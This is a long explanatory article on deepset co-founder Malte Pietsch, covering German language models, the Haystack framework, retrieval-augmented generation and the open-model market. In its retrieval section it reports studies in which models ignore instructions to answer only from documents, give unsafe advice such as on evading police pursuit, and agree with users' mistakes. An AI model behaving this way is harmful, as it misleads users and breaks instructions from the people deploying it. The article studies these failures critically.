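# Malte Pietsch of deepset on open-source language AI and the EU AI Act

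## Pietsch's career and the first open German models and datasets

Malte Pietsch is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of deepset, a Berlin company that makes Haystack, an open-source framework for building software around language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Developers use it to analyse or write text. Open-source terms let anyone use, study, change and share a release, though people disagree about how much a model's maker has to disclose about the training data for the model to count as open source. Since 2019 Pietsch has helped to publish code, datasets and models on open terms. The European Union has meanwhile passed the AI Act, which places duties on companies that put AI models and systems on the European market.

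### From custom projects to a product company

Pietsch has a master's degree with honours from the Technical University of Munich and did research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the biography in Startup Engineering's podcast episode *Deepset*. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists Pietsch as a data scientist at the company plista from 2016 to 2018. In 2018 Pietsch founded deepset with Milos Rusic and Timo Möller.

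Pietsch recalled in the interview *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools* that deepset's founders had about €5,000 in the bank. They had no outside investors for the first years. They had a few product ideas but did not want to commit to one at the start, so they sold custom machine-learning projects to large companies, including Siemens, Airbus and Springer Nature. An NVIDIA blog post from late 2019 described another project, in which deepset and PricewaterhouseCoopers were building a system to help strategists at the chip-maker Infineon search annual reports and market data.

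The Airbus project mattered most for what came later. While it was under way, Google released what Pietsch calls its first transformer model (evidently BERT), and the team trained its own version for Airbus's specialist field. Pietsch says this set the company's course. Project work was also very profitable, and he concedes that staying with it might have been easier financially. But the founders chose to build products because, he says, they wanted to see their technology running inside other people's applications all over the world. He still advises new founders to begin close to customers, even on work that does not fit the eventual product.

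deepset announced a $14 million funding round in April 2022, led by GV, Google's venture capital arm. deepset's *Announcing Our New Funding Round Led by Balderton Capital* (2023) reported a further $30 million in August 2023, in a round led by the London firm, when deepset had about 50 staff. In 2026 Welcome to the Jungle still listed that as the latest of three rounds and put the total at $45.6 million, which would make the first round about $1.6 million. deepset's page *Solving Today. Building Tomorrow* and a 2026 profile by AI Engineer list Rusic as chief executive and Pietsch as chief technology officer.

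### A language model for German

In 2018 Google published BERT, a design for models that analyse text but do not produce long answers. Chan, Schweter and Möller (2020) explain in *German's Next Language Model* how such a model learns. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and the network has to restore them from the text on either side. Given "Das Gericht wies die ... ab" ("the court dismissed the ..."), it should suggest a word like *Klage* (lawsuit). The text needs no labels, so any large body of text will do.

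The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of data for one task or field. To build a filter for offensive tweets, for instance, a developer adds a small output layer to the network and trains the whole network on a few thousand tweets that people have already labeled. The expensive general training happens only once, and anyone who can download the model can fine-tune it cheaply, so releasing a trained model helped people who could never have trained one themselves.

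Google offered a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, including German. deepset bet that a model trained only on German would handle the language better. Branden Chan, Timo Möller, Malte Pietsch and Tanay Soni published the resulting model, deepset's *German BERT*, on 14 June 2019. They had assembled about 12 GB of training text, with 6 GB from the German Wikipedia, 3.6 GB from news articles and 2.4 GB from Open Legal Data, a collection of German court decisions.

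Training ran for 810,000 steps on passages of 128 tokens and then for 30,000 steps on passages of 512. In each step, the program took a batch of passages (1,024 of the short ones), compared the network's guesses with the hidden tokens and slightly adjusted the network's parameters. The training took about nine days on a single cloud TPU v2, a Google machine-learning processor that customers rent over the internet, so it was within reach of a very small company.

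The team tested the model on five German tasks. Two came from the GermEval 2018 competition and involve classifying tweets. The coarse version separates offensive tweets from others, and the fine version also identifies the type of offence. GermEval 2014 and CoNLL 2003 involve finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and 10kGNAD involves sorting documents into classes. The team also ran the tasks on seven snapshots of the model from different points in the nine days of training, and was surprised at how early the scores came close to their maximum. On the coarse tweet task, even a network that started from random values and was trained only on the labelled tweets, not on the 12 GB of text, did well. Such a task can show little of the advantage of a better language model, which matters for the comparisons that follow.

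A year later, Chan and colleagues ran the same three tests on German BERT and Google's multilingual model. They scored the models out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. German BERT averaged 70.12 and the multilingual model 67.55. German BERT's lead came entirely from the tweets, where it scored 74.7 to 70.0 on the coarse task and 48.8 to 45.2 on the fine one. The multilingual model was slightly better at finding names, 87.44 to 86.87. Results on the tweets also varied so much between runs that Chan and colleagues repeated each test three times and reported the best result. NVIDIA's 2019 summary that German BERT was "only a couple percentage points ahead" seems about right. Still, two winners of an annual German language-processing competition had used German BERT.

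It remained unclear whether building a separate model for each language was the right plan. Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa covers 100 languages, and its large version averaged 73.18 in the same comparison, three points above German BERT, though it has 550 million parameters to German BERT's 110 million. deepset's documentation from this period encouraged developers to try XLM-RoBERTa even where a model for their language existed. The more durable argument for the German model was its size, since Google's multilingual BERT had 172 million parameters and scored slightly lower.

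Chan, Schweter and Möller published better German models, GBERT and GELECTRA, in 2020. deepset's list of publications, *Papers*, confirms their authorship, though people sometimes credit the models to deepset's founders as a group. Pietsch appears in the acknowledgements. With more than 160 GB of text available and a stricter form of the hiding exercise, in which all the pieces of a word are hidden together, a GBERT the same size as German BERT beat it by 2.23 points on average.

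Chan and colleagues thanked Pietsch and Soni for maintaining FARM, the software they used to test their models on the tweets. FARM (Framework for Adapting Representation Models) was a free Python library for fine-tuning. It treated every model as a language model plus one or more "prediction heads", the output layers that turn the language model's analysis into a label, a name or the position of an answer. A developer could keep the head and swap the language model when a better one came out, or put several heads on one model. FARM built on the Transformers library from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main platform for sharing models, and added features such as faster data preparation and a way to resume training after a crash.

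Of the four projects here, Pietsch's own share is easiest to measure in FARM. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, attributes 154 of the library's 570 recorded changes to him, the most of any of its 37 contributors. Chan follows with 101 and Möller with 100, though such counts measure activity and are weak evidence of who had the ideas. The library is now archived. deepset moved its core into Haystack and stopped maintaining the rest.

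FARM's documentation also gives advice that is relevant to deepset's later work. It recommends training a question-answering model first on large public datasets and then on a few examples from the customer's own field, and says about 2,000 of those can be enough. Elsewhere, the documentation uses aerospace engineering as its example of a specialist vocabulary, which may well reflect the Airbus work.

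### Answers marked by hand

The questions and answers in that advice are for extractive question answering, in which the model receives a question and a text and marks the passage that contains the answer. It gives each token one score for being the start of the answer and one for being the end, then selects the best-scoring stretch. Asked what the EU is according to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, it should mark "association of states". It can mark the wrong words, but it cannot make up words that are not in the text. To learn the task, it needs thousands of examples in which a person has written a question and marked the answer. The standard English collection, SQuAD, has more than 100,000.

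The pandemic gave deepset a chance to test the advice about small specialist datasets. *COVID-QA*, which Pietsch wrote with Möller, Reina and a fourth colleague in June 2020, presented 2,019 question-answer pairs on 147 scientific articles, most of them related to COVID-19. Fifteen volunteers, each with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, did the marking. Anthony Reina, a medical doctor at Intel, checked their credentials and every pair. The team took a model already trained on SQuAD and trained it further on the new pairs. To avoid testing it on questions it had already seen, they divided the pairs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

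Two measures are customary for such tests. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree with the marked answer word for word. F1 gives credit for overlap. Suppose the marked answer is "middle of 19th century" and the model picks "19th century". Exact match is zero. For F1, both of the model's two words are correct, so its precision is 1, and it found two of the four marked words, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

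F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

With the extra training, exact match on COVID-QA rose from 21.84 to 25.90 and F1 from 49.43 to 59.53. The larger gain in F1 suggests that the model had improved at finding the right place in an article but was still poor at matching exactly where the expert's answer began and ended.

Möller and colleagues acknowledged that these scores were low. They suspected that the material was partly responsible, since the questions were harder than those in SQuAD, the texts averaged about 6,100 tokens against 153, and the answers averaged 13.9 words against 3.2. They also suspected the scoring, because each question had only one marked answer and a model that chose a different but equally good wording got little or no credit. Having a single annotation per question also made it impossible to tell how well a second expert would have done, and therefore how much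 of the shortfall was due to the model.

The next dataset, GermanQuAD, addressed that problem. Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) described it in *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* and released it under a licence that requires only attribution. GermanDPR is a companion set for training search models. GermanQuAD has 13,722 questions on passages from the German Wikipedia. Of these, 11,518 are for training and have one answer each. The other 2,204 form a test set in which three people marked the answer to each question, independently or nearly so. A student wrote the question and marked the first answer, an experienced annotator marked the second, and workers at the crowdsourcing firm Crowd Guru supplied the third. After 76 wrong answers were removed, the test set had 6,536 answers.

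Möller and colleagues picked annotators who already knew something about machine learning, mostly students of computational linguistics, computer science and chemistry, instead of relying purely on crowdsourcing. They gave the annotators a two-hour workshop. An expert checked the first 300 questions and answers from each annotator, and the group met weekly to argue over samples. When writing questions, annotators had to reword the passage with synonyms and different syntax, so that a model could not simply look for matching words. Each question also had to make sense without the passage, so annotators could ask "When did Israel join the OECD?" but not "What year did Albert die?"

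All that labour costs money, and there were two cheaper options. One was to run SQuAD through machine translation and train a German model on the result. The other was to train a multilingual model on the English original and rely on it to carry the skill over into German. The paper compares both with the handmade data, on the German test set:

| Language model | Parameters | Question-answering data | Exact match | F1 | Top-1 accuracy |
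|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA base (German) | 110 million | translated SQuAD | 47.2 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| GELECTRA base (German) | 110 million | translated SQuAD, then GermanQuAD | 58.7 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base (multilingual) | 270 million | English SQuAD | 49.1 | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base (multilingual) | 270 million | English SQuAD, then GermanQuAD | 59.3 | 78.1 | 85.8 |
| GELECTRA large (German) | 335 million | translated SQuAD | 58.5 | 78.8 | 88.7 |
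| GELECTRA large (German) | 335 million | translated SQuAD, then GermanQuAD | 68.6 | 88.1 | 93.7 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 66.4 | 89.5 | 96.4 |

Top-1 accuracy is the most lenient of the three measures. It counts a hit whenever the model's best answer overlaps at all with a marked one.

GermanQuAD raised exact match by ten to twelve points in every pairing, and the choice between a German and a multilingual base model hardly mattered by comparison. Möller and colleagues call the small German model "slightly better" after the extra training, but it leads only on F1 and top-1 accuracy, while the multilingual model leads on exact match. The German model's main advantage is again that it does the same work with well under half the parameters, which matters when a company has to run it all day. The experiments therefore support using German data much more strongly than using a German language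 model.

Every GELECTRA model in the table was trained on translated SQuAD first, so the experiment shows that handmade questions add a lot on top of translated ones, but not how well they would work alone. English data did slightly better than translated data at base size, but those two rows also use different language models. The gains from handmade questions seem to level off early, as Möller and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 80% of the training questions, or roughly 9,200.

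The human row is perhaps the most useful for interpreting the older results. It comes from treating one of the three marked answers as a guess and the other two as correct. Even people's answers matched word for word only about two times in three, although they almost always overlapped. This supports the suspicion about COVID-QA's scoring. It also makes the large model's exact-match score of 68.6 somewhat less impressive. Although that score is higher than the human one, people were still ahead on the other two measures.

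Results on other datasets were mixed. On the German part of XQuAD, an existing multilingual test, training on GermanQuAD lowered the small model's exact match from 59.2 to 45.6 and its F1 from 75.5 to 70.9, but raised its top-1 accuracy from 82.9 to 85.0. The large model's exact match fell from 62.8 to 49.1 and its F1 from 81.1 to 73.4, while its top-1 accuracy rose from 89.2 to 90.7. Top-1 accuracy also rose on MLQA, another multilingual test, and on a private set of financial compliance reports.

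Möller and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the metrics. GermanQuAD's annotators tended to mark fuller answers, so a model trained on them would pick "in star constellation Lion" where the other dataset had "Lion", and lose the point. When the researchers checked mismatches by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the official ones or better. This explanation is plausible, and the human scores support it. But top-1 accuracy is weak evidence here, because longer answers overlap with the right one more often even if the model understands the text no better, and the paper gives no count from the manual check. A customer who needed short, clean answers from another kind of text could reasonably have preferred the model without GermanQuAD.

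The paper ended with a call for measures that compare meaning, and Pietsch worked on one straight away. In August 2021 Julian Risch, Möller, Julian Gutsch and Pietsch published *Semantic Answer Similarity*, a metric that scores an answer by how close it is in meaning to the marked answer.

In 2025 and 2026, developers still fine-tune small, inexpensive models of this type for single narrow tasks, and researchers use them and the older German datasets as benchmarks. In March 2025, German BERT's Hugging Face page showed 94,681 downloads in a month and 123 fine-tuned versions. *GeistBERT* (2025) uses German BERT as one of its baselines and introduces a newer German model that set a record on the fine-grained version of the 2018 tweet task.

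## Haystack and the use of retrieval against hallucination

The models that deepset trained on GermanQuAD can mark an answer in a passage, but something must first find that passage among the millions a company may have. Haystack began as software for both steps. In the early design described on deepset's *get started* page, a developer connected a Retriever, which picks out promising passages, to a Reader, which marks the answer in them. For the question "Who is the father of Sansa Stark?" the pair returned "Eddard" and the surrounding text. Pietsch recalled in *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools* that Haystack came out two or three years after deepset's founding, and that Netflix was among the early contributors and adopters.

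### Components and pipelines

Haystack is a Python framework under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Real Python's *Haystack*, each component does one job, such as retrieving documents or prompting a language model, and a pipeline connects components in a directed graph, where data flows one way along each connection. Each component declares the name and type of its inputs and outputs, and Haystack checks that the connections are compatible before it runs the pipeline.

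The graph in early search pipelines was also acyclic, so nothing could return to a component it had already passed. Pietsch discussed that design in a 2022 podcast outlined by Metacast. Later versions allow branches and loops, according to deepset's *Haystack Concepts Overview*, so a pipeline can send a faulty answer back to the model for another attempt. The documents are in a document store, Haystack's interface to a database such as Elasticsearch. Most pipelines now have a generator in place of the early design's Reader. The generator sends a prompt to a language model and returns the model's text.

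Pietsch explained this design in a deepset-sponsored conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk in 2023. He said Haystack is for "pragmatic builders", meaning people who want a language feature in their product and are not researchers. In his view, they should not have to commit early to particular technologies. A team might build a prototype on one database, find in production that it needs another, and switch without changing the application's logic.

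The documentation mostly supports this. Retrievers are specific to document stores, so a new database usually needs a new retriever, although both changes stay inside the pipeline. The team also still depends on Haystack itself. Version 3.0, released in 2026, removed the older generators and moved 30 components into separate packages. It also changed how Haystack computes document identifiers, so some users have to load their documents again, according to deepset's *Haystack 3.0.0* release notes.

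### Wrong with confidence

In the RedMonk conversation in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Pietsch called hallucination the most prominent way language models fail. He said the models are wrong from time to time and "then they're confident about it", with well-worded arguments that make the mistake hard to spot. Using an example from a demo the week before, he said that if asked whether Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed, GPT would most likely say no, or invent a story in which the bank failed in the financial crisis of 2009.

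The bank had in fact failed that March, too recently for the model's training text to cover it. A language model continues a text with likely words whether or not its training covered the subject, so it can produce a fluent but false account of the bank failing in 2009.

For Pietsch, how much this matters depends on who reads the output. A first draft of a contract is "perfectly fine", because a lawyer checks it as they would check a junior colleague's. He doubted that customers using an application directly would notice the mistakes. This seems right, but it assumes that the lawyer really checks the draft.

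Pietsch recommended retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. In this method, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the language model as the basis for its answer. The abstract of his June 2023 talk on the method at Berlin Buzzwords, *Connect GPT with your data*, lists four problems with language models in companies: they lack the company's own data, their information goes out of date, they hallucinate without showing sources, and their performance is hard to assess. Retrieval addresses the first three. For the last, Pietsch proposed collecting feedback from users.

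### One question from a publisher's archive

RedMonk's James Governor introduced the conversation with a story about a man in his 80s who runs a legal publishing firm in Germany. Just before Christmas 2022, the man had called deepset to ask how he could offer something like ChatGPT without giving his own information away. A user of the system deepset could have built for him might ask, for example, how much notice a tenant must give to leave a flat after twelve years. Under German law, the tenant has had to give three months' notice since September 2001, however long the tenancy. Before that, the notice period increased with the length of the tenancy and reached twelve months after ten years.

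Before anyone asks a question, converters turn the publisher's files into plain text, and a preprocessor splits each commentary into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, keeping the title, page and year with each one. An embedder, which is a small language model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The passages and their vectors go into the document store.

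When the question arrives, the pipeline turns it into a vector too, and the retriever fetches, say, the ten passages whose vectors match best. In the pipeline described on deepset's *knowledge graph* page, the next step is a ranker, usually a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders the passages. A prompt builder then combines the best few with the question and an instruction. deepset's sample instruction from August 2023 tells the model to answer "based solely on the given documents", to cite them by number, and to say so if they do not contain the answer.

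The generator sends all this to the language model, which might reply, "Three months, regardless of the length of the tenancy (Document 2)." The application can turn the document number into a link to the cited page of the commentary. Pietsch stressed to RedMonk that a user can trace an answer back to the documents behind it. The process does not change the language model, so when the law changes, the publisher only has to replace passages.

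### Finding the right passage

All of this fails if the right passage is not among the ten. In 2021, Möller and colleagues used GermanDPR, the companion dataset to GermanQuAD, to measure how often that happened with two search methods.

The older one, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

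The sum runs over the words t in the question, and f is the number of times t occurs in the passage. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "tenant" counts for more than "the". The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies a word's weight by 1, two by about 1.4 and ten by about 2, so repeating a word soon adds little. But BM25 only scores words that appear in the passage. If the tenant asks how early to "let the landlord know" and the commentary only has *Kündigungsfrist* (notice period), the most important match adds nothing to the score.

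Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. Möller and colleagues used two copies of the German model GBERT as encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Each encoder produces a vector, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With vectors of only two numbers, a question (2, 1) and a passage (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while a passage (1, −2) would score 0. Because the encoders are separate, the system can encode the passages in advance and only has to encode the question while the user waits.

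Training teaches the encoders to give a question a higher score with its own passage than with others. They learn little if the other passages are easy to rule out, so Möller and colleagues used BM25 to find "hard negatives", passages from Wikipedia that resemble the question but do not contain the answer. For the tenant's question, a passage on an employee's notice period would be a good hard negative. The dataset has three for each question, but the team trained with two because memory was limited. For each question, they also used the correct passages for the other questions in its batch of 40 as negatives. The training set had 9,275 questions and the test set 1,025, all with short answers.

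The team then searched 2.8 million passages from the German Wikipedia. Dense retrieval put the correct passage in the top ten for 60.98% of the questions, compared with 46.54% for BM25. The test may overstate the advantage of dense retrieval, because the annotators deliberately avoided the passages' wording when they wrote their questions. BM25 has a much better chance when a lawyer types an exact term or a statute number. But the test accepted only one passage per question, so some searches counted as misses may have found the same answer in another passage.

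Even so, the better method missed the passage for 39% of the questions, and no language model could have answered those from the marked passage. Search models have improved since 2021, and deepset has added ways to reduce misses. *Haystack 2.21.0* introduced components that reword a question in several ways, search with each wording and merge the results. Version 2.29 added components for hybrid search, which combines keywords with vectors.

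### What the model does with the passages

After a miss, an extractive reader can only mark the wrong words or none. A generator can do something worse, which is to answer from whatever its training left in its parameters. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the process as

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where the model G receives the instruction i, the retrieved documents D and the question q joined into one text, and produces the response r. The documents are just more input. Nothing in this arrangement forces the model to use them, or only them.

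An and colleagues, working at Bloomberg, tested how well eleven models followed an instruction to use only the documents provided. They asked 445 harmless questions and gave each model five random Wikipedia paragraphs. A model that kept to the documents should have got almost nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 2.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%. These figures leave out any wrong answers the models gave from memory. When the five paragraphs did contain the answer, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it 77.8% of the time. Pietsch had told RedMonk that with retrieval everything the model writes is based on the documents, which is the intention, but these models did not always work that way.

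The main part of the Bloomberg study was about harmful answers rather than false ones. An and colleagues asked the same models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and used the model Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and most of those came from harmless documents. In one case, a model turned a text about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a newer attempt to measure the same problem.

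The most direct test of the claim that retrieval prevents hallucination comes from the publisher's own field. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three American legal research tools that use retrieval. One of the vendors had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

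All three tools did better than GPT-4 without documents, but part of the improvement came from giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete response, either a refusal or an answer without citations, to 62% of the questions. When it and the Westlaw tool answered directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could often work out what had gone wrong. An answer can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%:

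| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, overruled, etc.) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning about the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Westlaw's tool often retrieved the right case but reported the opposite of what the court decided.

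The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates do not show how often a lawyer would meet a hallucination in ordinary work. They also describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The point about citations will probably stay relevant longer. A link to a real case makes a wrong answer look checked, and Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. Lawyers must then either read every source, which reduces the time saved, or take the risk, and Pietsch's contract draft is "perfectly fine" only if they read the sources.

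deepset as a company was open about the limits. In August 2023, deepset's *Detecting LLM Hallucinations in Haystack* (2023) conceded that even a model with retrieval and a clever prompt "can still hallucinate". The team had trained a small model to compare each sentence of an answer with the retrieved documents and label it as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. In a demo on 2022 earnings calls, it flagged an invented answer about a company whose calls were not in the database.

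Such a detector catches answers that depart from the model's documents, but it can't detect when a document is wrong or out of date. Suppose the publisher's archive still contains a commentary from 1995 that closely matches the tenant's question. If the model answers twelve months and cites the page, the detector will rate the answer as fully supported. Storing the year with each passage and excluding superseded editions would prevent this, but someone has to identify those editions.

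### Long contexts and searching agents

Some developers think retrieval is becoming unnecessary because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have grown so much. Pair's *Beyond RAG*, by a team that builds AI tools for Singapore's government, pointed out that GPT-4's window had grown from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in a year. The team chose to give the model whole documents, which avoids splitting them and losing the connections between passages. LlamaIndex, which makes a rival framework to Haystack, granted that most small collections would fit into a window of one to ten million tokens, and that having a model read everything can work better than a single search.

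This is persuasive for one contract or one case file, but the German Wikipedia in the GermanDPR test is far too large. Its 2.8 million passages had at least 500 characters each, which at about four characters per token makes some 350 million tokens, or 35 times the larger of those windows. Elastic's *Longer context ≠ better* reports that sending unfiltered data to a model with a very large window did worse than retrieval on price, speed and precision, though Elastic sells search software and so has an interest in that result. The Bloomberg study also found that models tended to become less safe as they received more documents. deepset's *Long-Context LLMs and RAG* (2024) combined the two approaches in a demo that still used retrieval but passed longer stretches of text to the model.

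The other challenge comes from agents, which are language models that choose their own next step. A fixed pipeline searches only once, but an agent can look at the results, reword the question and search again if the first search fails. deepset has largely accepted the critics' view on this point. According to its *Introducing Haystack 3.0*, the release moved agents "to the center of the framework" and came with two ready-made ones, for researching a question on the web and for retrieval from a company's documents.

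deepset's *Agent* page, from the documentation for version 3.5, describes the loop. The model receives the conversation and a list of tools, such as a search function. If it asks for a tool, Haystack runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. By default the agent stops when the model replies without asking for a tool, or after 100 rounds. Developers can insert their own code, called hooks, at set points in the loop, for instance to cap spending or to make a person approve a tool call before it runs.

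The agent's search tool still needs a document store and a retriever, so most of the older components remain. The steps no longer run in a fixed order, however, so the number of searches and the bill vary from question to question. For a publisher with thousands of similar questions a day, the fixed pipeline may still be the better choice. An agent also sometimes stops searching too soon. If the 1995 commentary comes up first and seems to settle the matter, the agent may well stop there and give the tenant the answer "twelve months".

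## The case for using several models, including open ones

Retrieval alone could not keep the legal publisher's information inside his firm, because if the language model runs on OpenAI's servers, every question sends OpenAI a few more paragraphs of his commentaries. James Governor raised this worry in RedMonk's *Haptics, Hallucinations, Retrieval-Augmentation and the multi-model LLM future*, and Pietsch went on to give a forecast for the whole market in his answer.

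### Data that cannot leave

Put in order, Pietsch's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Some of a company's data, and some of the questions its staff would ask, cannot go to an outside provider. Often they cannot leave the company's network at all.
2. The data behind a use therefore decides which models the company can choose for it.
3. Large companies usually have a mix of sensitive and harmless uses, so one outside provider cannot serve them all.
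4. So no supplier will get a monopoly. The market will look like cloud computing, with several suppliers in different segments and customers who use more than one.

The customers he had in mind were banks, private equity firms and aircraft manufacturers. He said they were happy to use OpenAI for some things, but the more interesting uses were often closer to their core business, and they would not hand over the data for those. They wanted to keep what is usually called data sovereignty, an organisation's control over where its data is processed and who can access it. The worry was topical because Samsung engineers had recently leaked source code and trade secrets by using ChatGPT, as Governor noted in *Haptics, Hallucinations, Retrieval-Augmentation and a multi-model LLM future* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the video.

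Pietsch had only lately come to this view. Over the winter he had thought that OpenAI was going to dominate.

The argument is missing a step. A bank that can't send its client files to OpenAI doesn't need several models for that reason alone, because it could run one open model on its own servers and use it for everything, including work that isn't sensitive. It has reason to pay for a closed model as well only if that model is better or cheaper for some tasks. Pietsch came close to this point when he said that performance might differ between uses. The argument also depends on open models being affordable and good enough for the sensitive work, and he offered some evidence that they are.

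### A few hundred dollars on top of Meta's bill

Pietsch named LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, and three models that followed within weeks: Alpaca from Stanford, Vicuna from a group of American universities, and one from Databricks (evidently Dolly, though the transcript has "Dall-e"). He said that training such models was less expensive than people thought, and that the fine-tuning had cost only about $300 to $400.

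That figure is about right for the fine-tuning, but it excludes the cost of training the original model. Vicuna's developers started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta reported took about 135,000 GPU-hours to train. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $135,000 to $270,000, several hundred times as much as the fine-tuning. Models that compete with the best cost far more. *Open Source AI* (Columbro, 2025) cited a reported $5.6 million for the Chinese company DeepSeek's training and $78 million for OpenAI's, though DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Pietsch did mention that the cheap models were based on LLaMA, and he was starting to say that the original training needed a different budget when Governor interrupted with a question.

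OpenAI had also contributed, though unintentionally. Stanford's team generated Alpaca's training examples with an OpenAI model, and Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

A bank could not have used either model in a product anyway. Meta licensed the first LLaMA for non-commercial research and gave its weights (the model's parameters) to researchers who applied, although copies leaked within about a week. Alpaca and Vicuna inherited the restriction. All three were therefore open-weight at most, because people could download the weights but the licence was not open-source. Dolly did not start from LLaMA, and its second version, from April 2023, allowed commercial use, so it supported Pietsch's case better than the other models on his list.

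Meta relaxed its terms that July with Llama 2. Most businesses could use the model, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission. People in the industry often ignore the distinction between open-source and open-weight models. deepset calls the Llama models "open source" in its announcement of a collaboration with Meta's Llama Stack, while its chief executive, Milos Rusic, has more recently called them "open-weight". DeepSeek's models have an unrestricted licence, but the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2025) reported that many advocates of open AI do not consider them open enough.

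How much this matters depends on the user. A bank mainly needs weights it can run and a licence that permits business use. A researcher studying what a model learned from also needs the training data, which the developers of the leading open-weight models rarely publish.

### The forecast and the market

Pietsch was predicting the market "in one year from now", and he was right that OpenAI would not get a monopoly. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40% and Google's 21%.

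But OpenAI lost that market share mostly to other closed models. Menlo put the open models' share at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Anthropic and Google are also outside providers, so the need to keep data in-house does little to explain their gains. The market split up as Pietsch expected, but probably more because of quality and price than because of the data restrictions he stressed.

Measuring spending or traffic may understate the use of open models, since a company that runs one on its own servers pays nobody per token. In McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, produced with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in early 2025, more than half of the technology leaders and developers surveyed said their organisations used open-source AI models, often alongside closed ones. This is compatible with the spending and traffic figures if many companies use an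 open model for a few tasks and a closed one for most, which is close to the mix Pietsch described.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading closed ones. Activant Capital's *The Future of Open Source AI* (2025) estimated that open models typically catch up with a given closed model within six months. This gap gives companies a reason to keep paying for closed models while running open ones for sensitive work, a reason missing from Pietsch's argument. Speakers on PyCon DE's 2026 panel *Stop Waiting, Start Shipping* recommended a similar division, with local models for sensitive data and closed ones for the hardest tasks. For the publisher's tenancy questions, a model six months behind the leading ones should be good enough, since the harder part is finding the right passage. An agent working alone on a long programming task is more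 likely to need the newest model.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China, but it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Pietsch takes that supply for granted in his argument, and European business leaders disagree about whether that is safe. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, Arthur Mensch of the French model-maker Mistral considers it a fundamental mistake to leave leading models to the United States and China. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European lab is unrealistic and would rather build applications on models bought from others. The European Commission's president leans towards Junestrand's view. SOOFI, a German public research project to train models of up to 100 billion parameters, offers a partial answer. Jan Plogsties, who works on it, says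 in Fraunhofer IIS's *LLMs in Transition* that Europe "cannot rely on the permanent availability of core services from other regions".

### Closed models in private clouds

The outside provider Pietsch described was a service that receives a company's data over the internet. Companies could already buy closed models in other ways. Microsoft had made OpenAI's models generally available in its own cloud that January. Patience (2025) observed in *Open Source vs. Proprietary AI* that by 2025 the big cloud companies were presenting themselves as neutral platforms for both closed and open models. Google now offers its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection.

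If a leading closed model can run inside the bank, the bank's need for secrecy no longer rules it out, and one supplier might serve every use. This possibility is a serious problem for the argument for using several models, and Pietsch did not discuss it with Governor.

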